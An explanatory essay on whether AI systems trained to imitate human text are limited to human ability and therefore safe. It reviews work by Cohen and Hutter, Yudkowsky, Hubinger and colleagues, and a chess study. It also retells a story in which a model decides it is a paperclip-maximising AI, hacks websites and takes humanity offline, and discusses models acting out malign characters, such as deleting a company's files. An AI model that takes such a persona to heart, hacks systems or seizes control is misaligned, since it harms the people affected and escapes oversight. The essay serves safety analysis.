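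Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the claim about safety. They argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very likely not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. Extended to any ability, their reasoning becomes the ceiling argument:

1. Training pushes an imitation learner to produce what a person would produce.
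2. No person has ever shown the ability in question. Nobody has taken control of all humanity, for example.
3. A system that showed it would be easy to tell apart from a person, so it would be a poor imitation.
4. An advanced imitation learner imitates people well.
5. An advanced imitation learner therefore probably won't show the ability.

Cohen and Hutter add a premise about motives, which is that very few people would accept human extinction even if they did control humanity.

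In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter who shared their conclusion thought the argument for it was weak. The commenter said that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do with that much power. Another replied that most people lose interest in more money and power long before they could take over the world, and that a good imitator would too. The first commenter doubted this, and guessed that more than 10% of people would take ten trillion dollars without anyone's consent if they could keep it. On this view, an imitator is safe mainly because it is weak, so the safety argument depends heavily on whether there really is a ceiling on its abilities.

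The training text seems to offer a way around the second premise. Although no person has taken over the world, the text includes many stories in which machines do, and a model can imitate those machines' words as easily as anyone else's.

### A model that decides it is Clippy

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is about a model called HQU. A researcher starts its training run and goes out for the night. HQU learns both by predicting text and by earning rewards on a huge range of tasks, some on live websites. During the night it acquires the concept of being an agent in a world.

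HQU then reads part of an old web page about Clippy, an AI that seems safe until it turns on people to make paperclips. To predict what Clippy says next, HQU works out what Clippy would want. It notices that Clippy's situation matches its own, and assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. Later it imagines Clippy seizing the computers that set its reward, which would bring far more reward than it has ever had. Even a tiny chance of that shifts its choices towards what Clippy would do, such as learning to hack. HQU takes those choices as further evidence that it is Clippy and raises the probability to 0.1%. Finally it breaks into a badly written website, which settles the question because a safe AI would not do that, and about a week later humanity is offline.

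The rise from 0.001% to 0.1%, which multiplies the odds by about 100, is self-delusion, since HQU is treating its own actions as evidence. If each Clippy-like choice were twice as likely to come from Clippy as from any other model, seven choices would be enough to produce that rise, because 2⁷ is 128.

But HQU's hacking ability comes from the millions of programming examples and security papers it has studied, not from the page about Clippy. It also already had access to the internet. The character gives it an idea of who it is, and it acts on that idea because of its reward training.

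Cohen and Hutter leave out the reward training and find an argument about pure imitators in the story, which they call the Character Destiny Argument:

1. An imitator of human text comes to believe that its recent actions are part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI.
2. It continues those actions in the way it expects the story to continue.
3. In the story the AI takes control of humanity and causes its extinction, so the imitator does too.

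They note that Branwen considers the scenario plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

### Taking over a story-world

Cohen and Hutter think the first step won't happen by default. People on Earth produced the training text, so a good predictor shouldn't favor the hypothesis that the text comes from inside a story about a superintelligence. The only exception they see is a prompt that deliberately starts such a story. They mention ChaosGPT, a program somebody set up in 2023 with instructions to destroy humanity.

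This part of the reply seems hasty. The two hypotheses are compatible, because people on Earth write stories about superintelligences, and a model has to infer what kind of document it is continuing. Nobody has to set this up deliberately. In one of the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, the AI speaker drifted into calling itself a god. We should expect the first step to happen sometimes, at least in the weak sense that the model predicts text of that kind.

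The second step is reasonable for a good predictor, but it doesn't determine how the story ends. In some stories the machine wins, and in others someone unplugs it. An imitator would write each ending about as often as authors do.

Cohen and Hutter object mainly to the third step. Suppose the model does treat the text as a story. It then predicts the words a human author would choose, and that author doesn't know how to take over the world. At best, the author can describe the machine's strategy in general terms. The events in the story will lead to the machine ruling the story-world, but the words that describe them are very different from words that would take over ours. Cohen and Hutter ask the reader to imagine writing such a story in a Google doc. The character would not take over the real world, even if its actions were sent to an internet terminal as the author typed. The same is true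 when a model imitates that author.

This objection works because "takes control" means different things in the argument's premise and its conclusion. An author can make a machine rule the world of a story just by writing that it does. But a sentence saying that the machine guessed the launch codes contains no codes, and any codes the author makes up are as arbitrary as the safecracker's 472. Vinge's Law limits the author, so it also limits a model that imitates the author's writing.

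Giving the imitator more knowledge wouldn't necessarily change this. A model might know enough about computer security to recognise "I'll have to spoof the mainframe" as nonsense, but if it is predicting a thriller, it should still write the line, because the screenwriter would have.

The reply is weaker for smaller feats. Some writers know methods that work or borrow them from experts, as the makers of *The Matrix Reloaded* did, so a model that imitates thrillers might reproduce a real attack. But a person devised that attack, so reproducing it doesn't raise the ceiling.

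### When predicting is harder than writing

Other objections to the ceiling argument don't depend on fictional characters. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it, so a system trained on human text can need more than human ability to do well.

He imagines a list on the internet where each entry is the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Someone could write an entry by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,633. A model predicting the entry is given 8,633 first and has to find the factors. If it tries the primes in order, it succeeds on the 24th, which is 89. When the primes have hundreds of digits, the writer still only has to multiply them, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors with an ordinary computer.

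Much ordinary text has a similar imbalance. The results section of a scientific paper reports outcomes that the scientists themselves may not have been able to predict. A person can spend an hour writing lyrics for a rap battle, while a language model has a limited number of processing steps to predict each token.

Yudkowsky's factoring example shows that a model could keep reducing its loss by improving beyond human ability, so the training objective has no ceiling at the human level. He doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers. Some commenters accepted his point about the ceiling but objected to his stronger claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". One pointed out that being human has no maximum score either, since cleverer people do better at it. An incentive to learn something also doesn't guarantee that a network of limited size can learn it.

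A model could also have superhuman ability without showing it. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can foresee their mistakes. When she plays that person, she makes the same mistakes, although she is less error-prone herself. Her performance would look human, as the ceiling argument implies, but the audience would learn little from it about what else she could do. With the list of primes, the ability would show, because a model that had learned to predict the list could factor a new number if somebody typed it in.

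Fiction can help raise the ceiling if it contains a puzzle. A detective novelist may choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model reads the clues first and has to predict the name. Training on thousands of such novels could make the model better at solving fictional murders than the novelists are. Describing the detective as a genius would not add to this, because the model learns from how the clues relate to the answer.

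Yudkowsky cites the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's view that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it. For the safecracking stories, that process is a novelist picking a number, so even a perfect predictor would learn about novelists rather than how to open safes.

### Asking for what no person could write

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers how a very strong predictor would respond to a prompt describing a text so good that no human could have written it. The paper treats such a model as predicting a world that it observes only through the text its developers collect. Given a prompt, the model infers what kind of world would have produced it and continues the text accordingly.

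They give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the most likely players of such a game were two brilliant humans, but by 2022 a computer was more likely. As AI systems improve, it becomes more likely that an AI wrote any given extraordinary text.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems write 1% of all mathematics papers. One in 10,000 of their papers meets some very high standard, compared with one in a million of the papers that people write. If a prompt makes clear that a paper meets the standard, then:

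P(AI | standard) = (0.01 × 0.0001) / (0.01 × 0.0001 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 50%

If only one human paper in ten million met the standard, the probability that a superhuman AI wrote a paper that met it would be 91%. A good predictor would then mostly try to imitate a superhuman AI rather than a person, so the ceiling argument would no longer apply in its original form.

A model prompted to write as a superintelligent AI would still have to work out what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues say that a much less intelligent model won't get a superintelligence's output exactly right, so we would see only the model's best guess. Conversely, they say that a model with a superhuman skill will predict a failed attempt if nobody who could plausibly have written the text has that skill. A prompt about superhuman authorship can therefore bring out an ability the model already has, but it doesn't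 give the model a new one.

Hubinger and colleagues got something close to a confabulated feat from GPT-3.5 in a small demonstration. They first gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they changed the heading to present the text as a technical report from ARC, a research group, it wrote that the report contained a full solution and then described in general terms what the report would cover. They thought the second prompt had at least seemed to get a real attempt, but they couldn't tell whether it was the best the model could do.

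Fiction is mostly an obstacle to getting superhuman work from an imitation learner. A document that claims an impossible achievement is usually better explained as a story, a joke or the work of a crank than as the work of a superhuman author. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" would suit an April Fools' Day post as well as a real book. They suggest ruling out fiction by adding evidence to the prompt, such as detailed technical reviews, news reports, signed endorsements from experts, or a date and web address.

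Future dates caused similar problems. One version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The results were erratic, and the model sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted the same article dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

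The effect doesn't require fictional superintelligences either. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor could infer that a superhuman AI wrote a text even if its training data contained no such text, because it should assign that possibility some prior probability. By late 2026 the possibility was less remote, at least in mathematics. A model trained on OpenAI's published proofs would imitate an AI system with real results, so human writers' ability would not limit what it could learn from the proofs.

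### Outvoting the players

Researchers have shown that an imitation learner can play chess better than everyone it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains this as a kind of majority vote.

Suppose three players each understand a different phase of the game. They always find the right move in that phase, and in the other two they choose at random among four plausible moves, one of which is right. A model learns from all three players equally, without knowing who made which move. In an opening position, one player always plays the right move and the other two play it a quarter of the time, so the model gives it a probability of (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 50%. Each of the three wrong moves gets about 17%. The table shows how often each player and each version of the model finds the right move.

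| | Opening | Middlegame | Endgame | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 100% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Player B | 25% | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Player C | 25% | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Model that draws moves from its probabilities | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model that picks the likeliest move | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A setting called temperature controls how the program chooses moves. At a temperature of 1 it draws them according to the model's probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player is equally likely to have made each recorded move, a model at temperature 1 can't beat the best player, because its average result is the average of the players' results. At a low temperature, the players' separate mistakes can cancel out.

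A vote can also make things worse. If two of the three players fall for the same trap, the losing move gets at least two thirds of the probability, and the model that picks the most likely move plays it every time.

Zhang and colleagues trained small models on games from the chess site Lichess, leaving out games by players above a chosen rating. The models saw moves and results but not the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, a model trained on players rated up to 1000 and another on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

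For the first model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This suggests that the vote helps most when a weak player might make a serious mistake. It also helps to explain the third model's failure. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the stronger group's moves, and suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble an error-prone 2000 player. With only three models, this explanation is plausible but not established.

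The result is a problem for the ceiling argument's fourth premise. A program that picks only the likeliest move no longer imitates any one player, and an observer could tell it from a player rated 1000 by its lack of blunders. But beating weak players is much easier than beating all people. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

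These experiments don't rely on fictional claims. The vote succeeds because players trying to win real games make the right move more often than any particular wrong one. A vote among the safecracking stories would be a tie between 1,000 combinations. A vote among film hackers would almost always produce "I'm in", because the films share that error. Lowering the temperature would make a model say this more reliably without improving its hacking.

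### A thousand ordinary workers

A group of imitators might do what no single person can, even if each one has only human ability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI which only imitates human goals and ways of thinking could still surpass people, because it could run many copies of itself in parallel and have them exchange information very quickly. Cohen also wrote the defence of imitators with Hutter.

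Suppose a person can check 200 lines of a program per hour for security flaws. Checking a million lines would take that person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. A thousand copies of a model working at the same speed would finish in five hours. Each copy might miss exactly what a person would miss, and its notes might be indistinguishable from a human reviewer's.

Even if each member of the group imitates a human worker perfectly, the group as a whole can therefore do more than one person could. No large organisation has taken over the world, and a defender of the ceiling argument could argue that the same limit applies to a group that imitates one. But organisations have to hire and train people, and their members can't share everything they know within seconds, so the historical record doesn't cover a group that can double in size in an afternoon.

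The extra ability here comes from computers. It would exist even if the training text contained no fiction, and a prompt containing "you are a superintelligence" would not increase it.

### Characters with real tools

An author can give a villain clear aims, such as a machine's wish to deceive its owners, without being able to devise a plan that would work. A model can imitate those aims and their simpler consequences without superhuman skill. For example, a model playing a vengeful AI could delete a company's files if it had access to them.

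Hubinger and colleagues would not trust a human who was doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, even with only human abilities. They think hundreds of such people could endanger humanity's survival, and they would be equally wary of a human-level AI that tried to act this way.

Fictional characters therefore weaken the argument about safety more than the argument about ability. Cohen and Hutter's premise about motives is that very few people would accept human extinction. This may be true of the people who wrote the training text, but some of their characters want extinction. Cohen and Hutter could reply that an imitator copies the author, who only wants to finish the story. That is a good reply as long as nothing carries out what the character says.

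They rely on the same condition to answer another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that a model able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and would use it to gain control over people. They describe a part of the model that works out which emails and payments would get some computers manufactured. The computers get made only if something sends the emails and makes the payments, and Yudkowsky doesn't show that the model would do so.

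In an AI agent, a program does send the emails, and it returns the results to the model. If a command fails, the model gets an error message and can try another. The author with the Google doc gets no such feedback. But feedback alone wouldn't turn "spoof the mainframe" into an attack. The model would also need to write commands that work, and by 2026 some models could do this well enough to take over small simulated company networks.

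Cohen and Hutter's safety argument covers only imitation learners. They contrast these with systems trained by reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible over long plans, and they think governments will need to restrict the spread of those systems. Most current chat models have been trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning. If one of them plays Clippy with access to a terminal, its idea of the character may come from a story, but it can have learned which commands to type from training that rewarded only commands that worked.
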